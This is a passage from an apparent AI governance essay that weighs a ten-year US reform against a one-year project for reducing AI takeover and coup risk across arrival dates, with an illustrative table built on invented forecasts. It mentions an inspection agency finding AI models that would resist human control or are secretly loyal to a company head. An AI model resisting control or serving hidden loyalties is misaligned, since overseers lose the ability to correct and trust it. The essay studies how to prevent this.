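Institutional work often helps both to prevent takeover and to improve the future if takeover doesn't happen. An agency that inspects AI models might find one that would resist human control, and might also find one secretly loyal to the head of a company. Taylor and MacAskill separate the two kinds of work only to simplify the argument, and say that many strategies do both. Still, a testing agency probably does more to prevent takeover, and better courts or legislatures do more to improve the future without it. Under the note's recommendations, the agency should then plan for the next two to ten years, and court reformers should plan for the 2040s.

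On Taylor's own figures, however, work to prevent coups in the United States counts for more if transformative AI arrives earlier. Multiplying the chance of American dominance by the chance of a coup gives a risk of 18.7% in 2027, 5.5% in 2035 and 2.5% in 2045. The rest of the risk in that row comes from China, where American reforms would have little effect. If a finished reform halved the American risk, it would add 0.026 to the value of the future in 2027, 0.009 in 2035 and 0.003 in 2045. The reform would count for more in 2045 than in 2027 only if people were about ten times as likely to avoid an AI takeover in 2045.

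But no large reform can be ready by the end of 2027. The table shows the gains from a ten-year programme, starting in January 2027, that gives auditors, courts and legislators real control over how the US government uses AI. The programme is assumed to progress steadily, with each tenth of the reform giving a tenth of the protection. The table combines Taylor's figures with two invented forecasts of when AI will arrive, one broad and one weighted towards early dates. Gains are in thousandths of the value of the best achievable future.

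| | AI in 2027 | AI in 2035 | AI in 2045 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from a finished reform | 25.8 | 9.4 | 2.6 | |
| Share in place | 10% | 90% | 100% | |
| Gain from the part in place | 2.6 | 8.5 | 2.6 | |
| Probability, broad forecast | 30% | 40% | 30% | 100% |
| Expected gain, broad forecast | 0.8 | 3.4 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Probability, early forecast | 60% | 25% | 15% | 100% |
| Expected gain, early forecast | 1.6 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 4.1 |

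(The totals use unrounded figures.)

On the early forecast, 2027 is by far the most likely arrival date, yet more than half of the reform's expected gain comes from the possibility of arrival in 2035. Moving from the later forecast to the early one lowers the total expected gain by less than a fifth, so someone who comes to expect transformative AI much sooner need not think this reform is much less worthwhile.

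Suppose a one-year project, such as a rule that the armed forces must buy AI from several suppliers, would give a quarter of the reform's protection and be ready by the end of 2027. Its expected gain is 3.1 on the broad forecast and 4.6 on the early one. If the two cost the same, the reform is better on the broad forecast and the project is better on the early one. They are about equal when the chance that transformative AI arrives in 2027 is a little over half.

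Some forecasters now put the chance above that level. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, the most bullish of them had given even odds of this happening before 2029. They changed their view mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. Greenblatt had also almost doubled his estimate of the chance of full automation by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. Forecasts that change this fast are a poor basis for repeatedly starting and cancelling a ten-year programme.

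The reform's expected gain depends heavily on the assumption that a partly finished programme gives some protection. If it protected nobody until it was complete, it would come a year too late for an arrival at the end of 2035, and its expected gain would fall to 0.8 on the broad forecast and 0.4 on the early one. Starting with the most important safeguards would raise the expected gain.

The example leaves out two things that favour later dates. Takeover is probably more likely with an early arrival, which would make the gains in 2027 less likely to matter. The reform would also bring ordinary benefits, such as fewer mistakes in government decisions. In the single-date model, these would add up to almost nothing by the end of 2027, about four years of full benefit by the end of 2035 and 14 years by the end of 2045.

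It also assumes that only the reform in place on the day AI arrives counts. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats METR's findings as strong evidence for an early arrival but only moderate evidence that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence, because a shortage of computing power could still slow it. If AI arrives early and takes off slowly, reformers would have more time to continue after 2027, which would raise the value of the reform in 2027. But Taylor's 22% coup risk for that date might also be too high, since it partly reflects an expected fast takeoff, and a lower risk would reduce the reform's value.

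An early arrival followed by a fast takeoff would leave time for very little institution-building. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) thinks superintelligence could well arrive by early 2028 and that most nontechnical people working on AI safety are pursuing plans unlikely to produce results in the next six to 12 months. Jurkovic recommends that they press AI companies to slow down or pause, or lobby California to require it, and turn to the federal government only after a much more serious incident than any so far. Lobbying California could work within a year only if the state already had a legislature able to pass such a law and officials able to enforce it.
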